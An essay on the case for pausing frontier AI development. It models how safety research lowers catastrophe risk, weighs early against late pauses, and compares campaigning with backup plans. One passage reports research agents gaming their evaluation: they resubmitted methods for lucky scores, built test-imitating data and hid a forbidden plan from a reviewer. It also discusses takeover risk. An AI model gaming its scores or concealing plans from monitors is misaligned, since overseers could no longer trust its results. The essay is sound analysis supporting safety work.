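*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) follows a company from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to top-expert-dominating AI, the level at which Plan A would pause. The AI Futures Project judges that this would take 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control. Gan presents the results as a worked scenario, not an estimate.

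The danger in this model has two sources. A company takes some risk every month that it runs a model of a given capability, and a further risk whenever it trains a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces both. The hazard, roughly the chance of catastrophe per month, is

λ = (*h* + *kv*) × e^(−*S*)

where *h* is the monthly danger of running the current model, *k* is the danger of each unit of added capability, and *v* is how fast capability is rising. A pause brings *v* to zero but leaves *h*, because the existing model stays in use. Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard *H*, and the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−*H*). A 75% chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39.

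Each month of research adds this much to *S*:

0.086 × [0.5 + 0.5√(*s*/0.05)]

Here *s* is the share of the company's compute that goes to safety research. At 5%, which Gan assumes is normal, the bracket equals 1 and a year adds 1.03. Every later model is then e^(−1.03), or 0.36, times as dangerous as it would have been. At 25%, the bracket equals 1.62 and a year adds 1.67, which makes every later model about 0.19 times as dangerous.

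| Share of compute for safety research | Speed of learning | Knowledge gained in a year | Later danger that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 60% |
| 5% | 1.00 | 1.03 | 36% |
| 25% | 1.62 | 1.67 | 19% |
| 55% | 2.16 | 2.23 | 11% |
| 100% | 2.74 | 2.83 | 6% |

With five times the compute, a company therefore learns 62% more. A company that stayed at 5% could learn the same amount in 19 months instead of 12. Doubling the speed of learning takes nine times the normal share, and even a company that used every chip for safety could not triple it. Time helps more than money in the model only because Gan assumed steeply diminishing returns to compute. Gan also assumed that half of normal learning needs no dedicated compute, since a company learns something by studying the models it already has in service. Gan uses the same formula for the rival countries in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

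Nobody has measured the 0.086 either. The AI Futures Project judged that a strict regime of outside risk assessments could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated that regime as a 12-month pause at the start, with compute held constant, and solved for the research productivity that gives 40%, which is 0.086. Because the model is built on that judgment, it isn't evidence that a year's pause would lower the risk that far. It is more useful for working out what else would follow if the judgment were right.

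The value of a year's pause depends heavily on how high a person thinks the risk is to begin with. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), applies the same proportional cut in cumulative hazard to different starting risks. The pause then lowers a 10% risk to 3.8% and a 5% risk to 1.9%, reductions of about six and three percentage points, compared with 35 points for someone who starts at 75%. Surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10%, although those answers don't assume an all-out race. A person who starts at 5% could accept every formula above and still doubt that a three-point reduction justifies a year without better models.

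Even in this fairly hopeful calibration, a year alone doesn't make the final system safe. The AI Futures Project has suggested capping each company's risk of causing a catastrophe at about 1% a month. Gan uses a slightly looser cap, and without any safety research, the most capable model in the scenario would pose 57 times the risk that cap allows. Reducing the risk to the cap takes at least 17 months if the company devotes all its compute to safety research, or almost four years at the normal 5%. If research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no schedule could meet the cap with a delay of a year or less.

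But the company doesn't have to do all of this learning during the pause. In the scenario, compute quadruples every year, so a company that did only safety research for a year could then repeat its original development schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half. If it put all the rest into safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 2%, but customers would get nothing for 30 months. A less severe version has seven and a half months of pure safety research, after which safety gets 40% of compute and customers get 39%. The risk is then 8%, and customers lose about half of the value of AI services over two years but only 4.1% over five. The five-year loss is so small because services become much more valuable toward the end of the period, when full service has resumed.

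### Early or late

The best time to pause depends on when the danger occurs. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of it falls in the last three months, when capability is rising fastest. A one-month pause at the beginning, with safety research at its normal 5%, reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117. The reduction shrinks the later the pause starts, and from month 15.9 a pause does more harm than good, because the existing model is by then dangerous to keep running and new knowledge can reduce only the little danger still to come.

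Gan also calculates that a 12-month pause at the start of the period would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%, even if nobody learned anything from safety research. Living with the current model for another year adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard. But the company's compute keeps growing during the pause, so afterward it passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster, which subtracts 0.201. If the pause starts after about month 12.8, it raises the risk instead.

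The saving of 0.201 comes entirely from the compute overhang, which Tom Davidson and others count among the main dangers of a pause. It is a benefit in Gan's model because Gan assumes that each step in capability is equally dangerous however quickly a company takes it. If hurried steps are more dangerous, because nobody has time to test the new model before it starts building the next one, rapid catching up could cancel or reverse the saving. This result is therefore weak support for an early pause. Gan's case for an early pause is stronger when the company does learn something from research. In that case, pausing at the start for 12 months and moving its research compute to safety cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and starting the pause later does no better.

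People who prefer a late pause object that safety researchers will have better tools and more realistic models to study later. Knowledge gained from weak models might also not apply to strong ones. Gan tests both ideas with the same 12-month pause.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best month |
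|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting helps noticeably only if both ideas are true, and then it gains about three points, which is a small reward for the risk of getting the timing wrong. No one can identify the best month in the last row without knowing the whole curve, and a company or government that aimed for month 9 could easily act at month 16. A much larger jump in productivity would favor waiting more strongly, and Bostrom expects something like that once developers can experiment on a system close to superintelligence.

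"Early" in this model still means after AI has fully automated software engineering. People at the leading companies still direct the work of their coding agents, so a pause today would probably come before month zero of Gan's 18 months. According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), Amodei thinks 2023's models were too weak to justify a pause and has compared research on their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". The Indian Express quotes him as believing that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

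Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks a year or two is far too little, even with AI systems speeding up the research. He believes that getting the risk very low takes many years of slowdown, which is longer than the US lead over China allows and so requires an international deal. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume slowly only if talks fail. The size of the unsolved problem matters more here than the shape of Gan's curve. If the work needs ten years, starting nine months earlier or later matters much less than whether anyone can keep the pause going.

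Politics complicates the choice further. *ai pause the case for asap*, a 2026 post, disputes the idea that supporters have a limited amount of "pausing credit" to save for the crucial moment. It argues that nobody can stop development at the exact second it becomes necessary, and that a first pause would build the machinery and confidence for a second. Commenters were less sure. One said that after the coronavirus pandemic, parts of the public seemed less willing to accept strict measures again. Another thought a pause while the danger was still low could discredit the idea of pausing, and gave about even odds that an early pause would help a later one.

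The Commerce Department's withdrawal of Anthropic's models that June did not apply to training, though some took it as proof that a government could stop development quickly when it had to, which would make waiting less risky. One commenter thought the withdrawal did little to slow development while greatly reducing outside scrutiny of what the companies were building. A government in a hurry might well repeat that mistake, because withdrawing a product is simpler than finding and stopping every training run behind it.

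### Where the people and chips would go

The leading companies don't regularly publish how they divide compute or staff between safety and capability research, so most figures are guesses. In Gan's scenario, safety research gets 5% of compute, capability research 50% and customers 45%, a safety-to-capability ratio of one to ten. In a rough comparison from online debate, yearly spending is $0.1 billion on AI safety and $200 billion on AI capabilities, a ratio of one to 2,000.

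The two ratios differ so much partly because they count different things. The $200 billion appears to include data centers that also serve customers, while the $0.1 billion probably omits much of the safety work inside the companies. The $200 billion figure is also out of date, since the four largest cloud companies now spend more than three times that on capital projects. Safety is far behind in both ratios, but neither is precise enough to show what a pause would change.

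Estimates of staff are a little firmer. Stephen McAleese, who has counted the employees of AI safety organizations, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy and other non-technical work. Scher and colleagues thought thousands or tens of thousands of people had the skills for frontier research. If a pause released 5,000 of them and one in five moved to technical safety, that field would grow from about 600 people to about 1,600. The newcomers would know how large models work, and money can't quickly buy that knowledge elsewhere.

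They would also need salaries and chips, and a pause doesn't guarantee either. In Gan's model, a year of pause leaves 11% of the later danger if a company moves its freed research compute to safety, but 60% if it uses every chip to serve customers. The AI Futures Project has listed a pause with all compute serving customers as one option for slowing US companies.

Commercial pressure would push in the same direction. During a pause, a company could sell only its existing models, and chips used for safety research would earn nothing. OpenAI found in August that when it restricted one use of compute, its researchers moved most of that compute to other models. Promises about shares of compute have not been reliable either. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on aligning superintelligence, but it dissolved the team less than a year later.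 Governments could require a minimum share by law, and some of the insurance plans would include this requirement whether or not a pause happened.

Total funding might also shrink. Elon Musk's company xAI had recently raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and development when he endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Few investors would pay as much for research that a company could not use to sell something new. Donors whose wealth is in AI shares would also have less to give.

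If a pause cut a company's compute by 80% and the company raised the share used for safety research from 5% to 25%, safety research would have the same amount of compute as before. Gan's formula would still show a 62% improvement, because it uses the share of compute rather than the amount. A regulator who tracked only the share could also mistake this change for an increase in safety compute.

A smaller budget would not ruin the research if returns diminish as steeply as Gan assumes. If safety compute fell by half and learning followed the same square-root rule, a year of research would leave 41% of later danger instead of 36%. Losing experienced people could hurt more, but the formula has no term for them.

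The length of a pause affects companies' incentive to fund safety research. When OpenAI stopped training in September until it had repaired its network filters, spending on the repair brought the restart closer. A company under a longer pause has the same incentive if it can restart by passing a test it expects to pass, though it also has a reason to make the results look reassuring. Under an indefinite pause, when nobody can say when the conditions for restarting will be met, more spending might not bring the restart any closer. Public money would probably have to replace much of the companies' own, as it does in other fields where the benefits are distant and no single firm can collect them.

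### Whether research stalls without new models

In 2023 Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the open-source AI group EleutherAI, argued that time would achieve little if researchers had no new models to study. People rarely get a complex system right on the first try, so researchers make progress on alignment by applying a method to a model, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. A pause would have limited them to studying GPT-4 and weaker models, which Belrose thought they could already align fairly well.

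Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on. They worked on theory, philosophical argument and toy problems, and Belrose thought little of this work had proved useful for modern systems. The practical advances came afterward, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Belrose expected a pause to bring back the earlier conditions, with plausible ideas becoming orthodoxy because nobody could test them.

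That history is a poor match for a pause, because researchers before 2020 had no capable model to study, while researchers during a pause would have the best ones ever built. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in his essay *We're Not Ready* that same year that people could already learn a huge amount about alignment from the models of the day. Amodei agrees with Belrose about 2023 but with Karnofsky about 2026. If the parties found after a few years that research had stalled, they could agree to train a slightly stronger model and stop again, though past temporary bans make it uncertain that they would.

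Belrose's second point, which has aged better, is that alignment and capability research are hard to separate because methods that make a model obey its developers also make it more useful. Training on human feedback, for example, turned models that only continued a text into assistants that people would pay for. A treaty that restricts research on general capabilities, like the draft by Scher and colleagues, could therefore block some of the safety work that the pause is supposed to allow. Inspectors would have to judge experiments case by case, and a researcher might wait months for permission to run one.

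### Ten failures and 1,601 attempts

An experiment from August 2026 tests more directly whether researchers can still learn from old and small models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user) and giving in to jailbreaks. The faulty models were all openly available and small, with about 2 to 7 billion weights, and some dated from 2024.

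For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. After an automated monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200. A separate program then scored the model on three to five tests. The score was a geometric mean, so a method had to improve the model's result on every test to score above zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents could read one another's results on a shared forum.

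The agents reduced all ten faults. For each fault, the leading method also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further checks still helped on models up to 4.7 times as large. The results undermine the strong form of Belrose's claim, because models weaker than the frontier still had serious faults and researchers could still find better ways to fix them.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers, who averaged two and a half years in the field, for ideas on seven of the faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing how they performed, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Giving the agents a human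 idea to start from didn't change their results.

The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher. A million dollars would buy either 6,700 hours of human work or 250,000 hours of agent work, not counting the cost of the chips that train the small models. For problems of this kind, extra funding now buys much more work than it did when every experiment needed a person.

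This research would also be possible under a very strict pause. An H200 running at half its top speed performs about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations in 30 minutes. At 30 minutes each, all 1,601 methods that the agents proposed would need about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a seventh of what the draft by Scher and colleagues allows for a single run without approval. The agents need only a finished model, which would stay in service. But an agent that can propose a training method, try it and keep whatever raises the score can also use that process to raise scores on a capability test. A rule about what approved models may work on would have to allow this research while forbidding work on capabilities.

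Other limits would remain even with more hours. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score, while a few built training data that imitated the test or hid a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that pursued its score harder could tamper with the evaluation itself.

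Belrose's argument still holds for faults that nobody has seen yet. Some have no test because they are new at the frontier, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Without a test, the agents have no score to improve. Other faults may appear only when a model works alone for days, which makes each experiment slow and expensive. The break-in at Hugging Face is a plausible example of an unseen fault. The models of 2023 could hardly have managed it, so nobody studying them would have observed it.

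A long pause would therefore probably bring progress, but the progress would slow as researchers ran out of things to learn from one generation of models. Gan's formula doesn't include this slowdown. For a ten-year pause at the normal 5% share, it reduces the danger of every later model by a factor of about 30,000, which is hard to believe if researchers are studying the same models throughout. The formula is more credible for delays of about a year, which Gan used it to study.

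Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to aligning a successor. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before that model had received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. This is encouraging for using today's models to align the next ones, but it covers only faults that people had already named and could measure.

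### Choosing what to work on

Much of alignment research has no score to improve. Someone has to judge whether a proposed way of detecting deception is likely to work on a system that doesn't exist yet, and a bad choice can waste a year. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can make such choices. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals, which experienced safety researchers scored, discussed in pairs and scored again. They kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

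The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. Two other leading models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close to the 50% that guessing would give. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5 may have done little better than chance.

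The human figure comes from clear cases, which makes it less impressive. Before discussion, the researchers' estimated agreement with one another was 53%. It rose to 68% after they had talked and set aside the judgments they were unsure of, and to 77% when counting only pairs with a clear gap in scores. Some of the early disagreements were about how well a technique would work, and others came from misreading the proposal. Agreement also doesn't prove that the researchers were right, since nobody carried out the 92 pairs of projects to see which succeeded.

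*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness in a larger test that did not focus on safety. Six language models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, and the test compared them with papers published in the same fields in 2026. The models identified the right tasks and general methods but rarely the concrete approaches that researchers pursued. In a blind review, experts rated the AI proposals close to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in their chance of success. The proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, so the models were apparently not finding good ideas that people had missed.

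If agents can cheaply carry out research but can't reliably choose it, experienced people become the bottleneck, and a field of about 600 people can't grow tenfold in a year by raising salaries. Extra years, unlike extra chips, would let the existing researchers argue through more proposals and train newcomers, who could then direct far more agents than the field can supervise today. This favors starting a pause early, but if models soon learned to judge research well, as Baig and colleagues think they could, that would favor a late pause. On 74 pairs of proposals that answered different research questions, Fable 5 already matched the researchers' choices 69% of the time.

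## Why supporters of a pause still want insurance

Experienced safety researchers and the money to employ them are scarce, so supporters of a pause have to decide how much of each to devote to securing one and how much to preparing for its failure. Many devote some to preparation because a pause may never come, may be too short or may break down, and some work would reduce the danger in all three cases. Much of that work takes years, so it can't wait until a pause has failed.

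"Insurance" here means preparing in advance to limit the harm if a pause fails, much as sprinklers limit the damage from a fire. The name is slightly misleading, because ordinary insurance pays out after a loss, and nobody could compensate people for a catastrophe of this kind.

The easiest claim to accept is that a pause may not come. Washington and Beijing have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, and even *AI 2040* gives a deal like its own at most a 20% chance. There is also good support for the claim that preparation should start before a pause fails. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky wrote that information security could take years to build up, and that nobody could put a date on the breakthroughs alignment needs. If the work takes three years and the race after a broken pause lasts one, a team that starts when the pause breaks will finish only a third of it. To finish it all,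 the team would have had to start two years earlier. Supporters of a pause argue mostly about whether any work done now would help much in a race.

### Supporters who plan for failure

In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) supports a global pause that lasts for decades if possible. He thinks people should work hardest for a pause because it offers the best chance of survival, but should also be "prepared to execute Plan C competently as a backup". Plan C is his label for a world in which the race continues and the most safety-minded companies use whatever lead they have to work on alignment. According to Alexander, people worried about AI risk thought a pause was hopeless until about 2023 and prepared mainly for a race. He thinks they were right to put more effort into a pause after ChatGPT alarmed the public, but that some have now gone too far and would give up the backup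 for almost no benefit.

Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about even if companies build AI as fast as they can. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He thinks the world should probably slow down now, but his main job is leading the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail completely.

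Others expect much less from a backup plan but still want one. Alek Westover argued in late 2024 that alignment research done during a race could not reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He wanted a pause even though a ban on computing power would also stop experimental alignment work. But he added that "obviously we should have plans for in-case it doesn't pan out", and gave "desperate alignment efforts" as an example.

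According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the AI Futures Project recommends a deal between governments but also has a roadmap for a responsible company to follow if there is no deal. The roadmap is labeled a very rough draft, so it is less finished than the main plan.

*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* (2026) gives a more general reason for having several plans. Google's safety plan of April 2025 depends on at least eight conditions and fails if any of them is false. If each of eight conditions independently had a 90% chance of holding, the plan would have a 43% chance of working. With three unrelated plans that each had that chance, the odds that at least one worked would be better than 80%. Real plans are usually related, so a second plan adds less than this calculation suggests. For example, governments too divided to agree on a pause may also be too divided to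 regulate their own companies.

According to the post, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, is the broadest published plan. Barnett and Scher prefer to build an "off switch" for AI development and then halt development, but they also work out what a good outcome would require in other possible futures.

### Putting numbers on the choice

Let *p* be the chance that a pause comes and *b* the chance that it then breaks down. The risk of catastrophe is *h* if the pause holds, *k* if it breaks down and *n* if it never comes. Then

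total risk = *p*[(1 − *b*)*h* + *bk*] + (1 − *p*)*n*

The part in square brackets is the average risk in a world that pauses. A pause that ends too soon counts as one that breaks down.

The values *p* = 0.2, *b* = 0.5, *h* = 0.15, *k* = 0.60 and *n* = 0.75 are assumptions chosen for illustration. With these values, a world that pauses has an average risk of 0.375, and the total risk is 0.2 × 0.375 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.675, or 67.5%.

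If insurance lowers both *k* and *n* by 0.10, the total falls by 0.09, to 0.585. If campaigners instead raise the chance of a pause from 0.20 to 0.25, the total falls by 0.019, to about 0.656. Insurance would match that reduction by lowering *k* and *n* by only about 0.02.

Insurance does well in this example because it helps both when there is no pause (80% of cases) and when a pause breaks down (another 10%). A campaign that raises *p* by 0.05 produces a pause in an additional 5% of cases, and half of those pauses break down anyway. The next table uses different assumptions.

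| Assumptions | Saving if insurance lowers *k* and *n* by 0.10 | Saving if *p* rises by 0.05 | Cut in *k* and *n* that makes the savings equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.090 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| A pause is likely (*p* = 0.8) | 0.060 | 0.019 | 0.031 |
| A pause never breaks down (*b* = 0) | 0.080 | 0.030 | 0.038 |
| A pause is likely and never breaks down | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.150 |
| A broken pause is worse than none (*k* = 0.90) | 0.090 | 0.011 | 0.013 |

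Even when a pause is 80% likely, the same insurance still saves 0.06, mostly because pauses can break. Campaigning is the better choice only in the fourth row, where a pause is likely and cannot break.

The last row covers a danger Karnofsky described in 2023. He wrote that "if it were all up to me, the world would pause now", but he feared that campaigners would get a partial pause instead. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others, or governments might ban large training runs without restricting work on algorithms or chip production. When such a pause ended, progress could be much faster and the international race more intense than if there had been no pause. With *k* at 0.90, a pause with more than an 80% chance of breaking down would be worse than no pause.

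Some published estimates are less pessimistic than these inputs. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, put the risk of AI takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and at 75% with almost no effort. The example therefore assumes that the risk without a pause is about as high as in his worst case. Christiano's 50% would be a more moderate choice. If *n* is 0.50 and *k* is 0.40, insurance that lowers both by 0.10 still reduces the overall risk by 0.09, because that reduction depends only on *p* and *b*. Raising *p* by 0.05 reduces the overall risk by just 0.011. Greenblatt concluded that people should concentrate on the cases where a leading company has only months to spare, or where only a small team inside it is trying to reduce the risk.

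The formula doesn't settle where a donor should give, because it leaves out cost. If $10 million could either raise *p* by 0.05 or lower both *k* and *n* by 0.01, campaigning would be the better use, saving 0.019 rather than 0.009. Nobody knows how much $10 million would actually change these numbers. The effect also changes as funding grows, since the first few people in a neglected area usually achieve more than the next few in a crowded one.

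Michael Dickens, a donor who favors a pause, applied that reasoning to a different risk in *Where I Am Donating in 2025*. If there is an 80% chance that an AI aligned with humans would also be good for animals, there is a 20% chance that it would not be. That outcome is less likely, but work to prevent it gets much less than 20% as much funding as AI safety, so an extra dollar may do more there. This argument supports whichever of insurance and campaigning has less money relative to its promise. That need not be insurance, since Herd and cousin_it note in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026) that substantial money and effort already go to both alignment and slowing AI down.

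### Whether insurance encourages racing

The argument so far assumes that work on insurance doesn't change *p*. The main objection is that it would, because if people hear that researchers have a plan for surviving the race, the race will seem more acceptable and governments will have less reason to stop it.

In the example, insurance that lowers *k* and *n* by 0.01 saves 0.009. That saving would disappear if the same work also lowered the chance of a pause from 20% to about 17.6%. A small shift in public or official opinion could do that, so weak insurance could easily do more harm than good.

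Insurance that lowers *k* and *n* by 0.10, however, would leave the total risk at 0.65, below the original 0.675, even if it destroyed every chance of a pause. This is partly because a pause was unlikely to begin with. If *p* started at 0.8, a fall to about 0.62 would cancel the benefit. The objection therefore gets stronger as a pause becomes more likely, and someone who dismissed it in 2023 might reasonably accept it during treaty negotiations.

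Some evidence suggests that confidence in safety work and opposition to a pause go together. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei must believe careful operation can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic demonstrates responsible practices and competition spreads them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in it. Mowshowitz likes this, but points out that building frontier models to gain this influence also pushes rivals toward superintelligence.

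The criticism applies to companies that build frontier models. It is much weaker against a theorist at the Alignment Research Center, whose work puts no competitive pressure on anyone. It also doesn't establish whether Amodei opposes a pause because he trusts the safety work, or opposes it for other reasons and cites the safety work in support.

Racing would still look unattractive if insurance were described accurately. In the example, an insured race has a 65% chance of catastrophe, compared with 32.5% for an insured pause. Raising the chance of a pause by 5 percentage points lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1.6 points with insurance and 1.9 points without it, so campaigners keep most of their reason to campaign. The harm would come from people who advertised the protection and left out the remaining risk. Researchers can make that harder by publishing the figures for protection and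 remaining risk together.

A campaign can also suffer if its supporters seem to contradict one another. Seth Herd raised this problem in *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. People should shut AI development down if alignment is very hard, but mostly work on alignment if it is easier. When equally confident experts tell the public both things, the messages tend to cancel out. Herd later debated how to divide the effort with the pseudonymous writer cousin_it. They exchanged and revised their statements privately before publishing them in November 2026, and by then each had convinced the other on many points. It may be easier to agree on how to divide the effort than on how hard alignment is.

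### The case for putting everything into stopping

The "SURA" in Alexander's title stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", his name for the view he opposes. He defines it as the view that companies, countries and employees should stop work on advanced AI whether or not anyone else does, and should have no plan for what happens if the race continues. Mowshowitz says in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that few people hold the full version, and that even a milder version with some fallback is a minority position. But several of the arguments behind it are serious.

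One argument against insurance concerns the size of the stakes. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks it is far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping too much. She thinks there is little risk that development would not restart for an extremely long time, and she compares people who worry about that to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out for fear of never getting warm again. On this view, perfecting a backup takes time away from stopping dangerous AI. The argument is good against people who would delay a pause until its terms were perfect, but weaker against insurance, since a person can support the quickest possible stop and still prepare for its failure.

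A more direct argument against the backup is that it will not work. Alexander thinks a really good version, in which safety-minded companies have a comfortable lead, has at least a 90% chance of success. He reached this rough figure by starting with his overall estimate of a 25% chance of disaster and assuming that a well-run backup would have a little less than half that risk. Oliver Habryka replied that it was "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to 12 months.

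If Habryka is right that no available work can lower *k* or *n*, insurance has no benefit at any value of *p*, and all the effort should go into stopping. But a person would need to be very sure he is right to choose that. Someone who gives Alexander's side only a one-in-four chance of being right, and thinks insurance would then lower *k* and *n* by 0.10, should expect an average reduction of 0.025, slightly more than the 0.021 at which insurance matches a five-point rise in *p*.

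Mowshowitz, who doubts Alexander's optimism, adds that the backup could fail even if alignment is possible. The companies might know what to do but carry it out badly, or they might align their systems and then use them in ways that end in disaster.

The formula also can't represent a moral argument. If a technology might kill everyone, perhaps nobody should help build it, even if it would be built without them. Mowshowitz thinks this is roughly right, and rejects the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. But the rule forbids only building dangerous AI, and still allows people to prepare for the possibility that others will build it. It counts against an insurance plan that requires a safety-minded company to stay at the frontier, but not against better security or theoretical research done elsewhere.

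Despite his title, Mowshowitz accepts Alexander's main point. He agrees that a pause is the best outcome but probably won't happen, and that many of the good futures therefore depend on the backup. He also agrees that the world as a whole should pursue both, but disputes that every person or group should. A campaigner who is good at persuading legislators may do the most good by campaigning full time while someone else writes the backup plan. The formula is consistent with this because it adds up everyone's effort, however each person divides their own.

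### Safety researchers inside the companies

People who work on safety at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind face this dispute when they decide whether to keep their jobs. By staying, they can test the newest models and be there if their company ever has to use its lead over competitors to work on alignment. If they leave, they can warn the public freely, and their work no longer makes the company's products more useful and respectable.

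Resignations seem to attract attention. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz describes lawmakers rushing to learn about AI after the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic. Nate Soares, who used to struggle to interest politicians, went to Washington in October to meet one representative, and about six members of Congress came in to ask basic questions such as how much time was left. The break-in and the resignation came within a few months of each other, so it is hard to know how much attention each attracted alone. Among voters, the pollster David Shor found that concern about AI had grown as much in one week as in the previous year, but the issue still ranked only 22nd out of 39.

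By this formula, if a group of departures weakened a company's safety work enough to raise *k* and *n* by 0.01, they would have to raise the chance of a pause by about 0.024 to make up for it. One resignation is unlikely to have either effect. A famous researcher whose departure leads the news might raise the chance of a pause that much, while a little-known engineer who runs an important monitoring system might do more good by staying.

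The type of work matters at least as much. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. His job would not count as insurance. Someone who checks a model for signs of deception before its release has a much better case for staying, though this research can make the model more useful and so speed up the race.

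Some critics want safety staff to leave for a harsher reason, which is that good safety work prevents the few small accidents governments may need before they will act. But nobody can ensure that the next accident will be small. Safety staff who left for this reason would also be giving up a fairly definite reduction in harm for a speculative change in politics, and they may have no influence over how governments respond.

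Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In the version Irving defends, a frontier company announces that it has stopped capability research and defines the pause to suit its own teams. It moves staff to alignment and existing products instead of firing them, and resumes training if its rivals don't follow. Such a pause could both raise the chance of a wider one and provide insurance. The company would lose some of its lead, which Alexander wants to save until the last moment, when researchers would have the most advanced systems to study.

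Irving also doubts that companies would find it easier to promise to stop only if others do. A company that did so would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had stopped, and companies rarely act on such evidence. Protesters asked for this promise outside AI company offices in March 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026). Demis Hassabis had already agreed informally to something similar, while Anthropic expressed interest but made no explicit commitment.

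### Insurance for people who do not want a pause

The same reasoning applies to people who think AI development is going well enough to continue. They could be wrong and would then want some way to stop it, so the ability to pause is their insurance.

Suppose such a person thinks there is a 90% chance that development will stay safe and a 10% chance that something will go badly wrong with a new generation of models. In the second case, the risk of catastrophe is 50% if nobody can stop the race and 20% if governments can. The ability to pause lowers the total risk by three percentage points (0.1 × 0.3), even though this person expects never to use it.

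*Pacing the Frontier*, the statement by employees of the leading companies, similarly warns that society "may need the option to buy time". Amodei signed it but later called an actual pause infeasible and undesirable. The two positions are consistent if he sees the option as insurance. Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, wrote that people could only capture AI's benefits while managing its risks if they built the tools for pacing "before we need them". John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing these tools voluntarily, without waiting for the US government.

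Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes for himself. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he treats the ability to restrain AI capabilities as one of three things that safe development depends on, along with progress in safety research and the ability to evaluate risks. If an evaluation finds that a model is too dangerous to build on and the safety research isn't ready, restraint is the only option left of the three.

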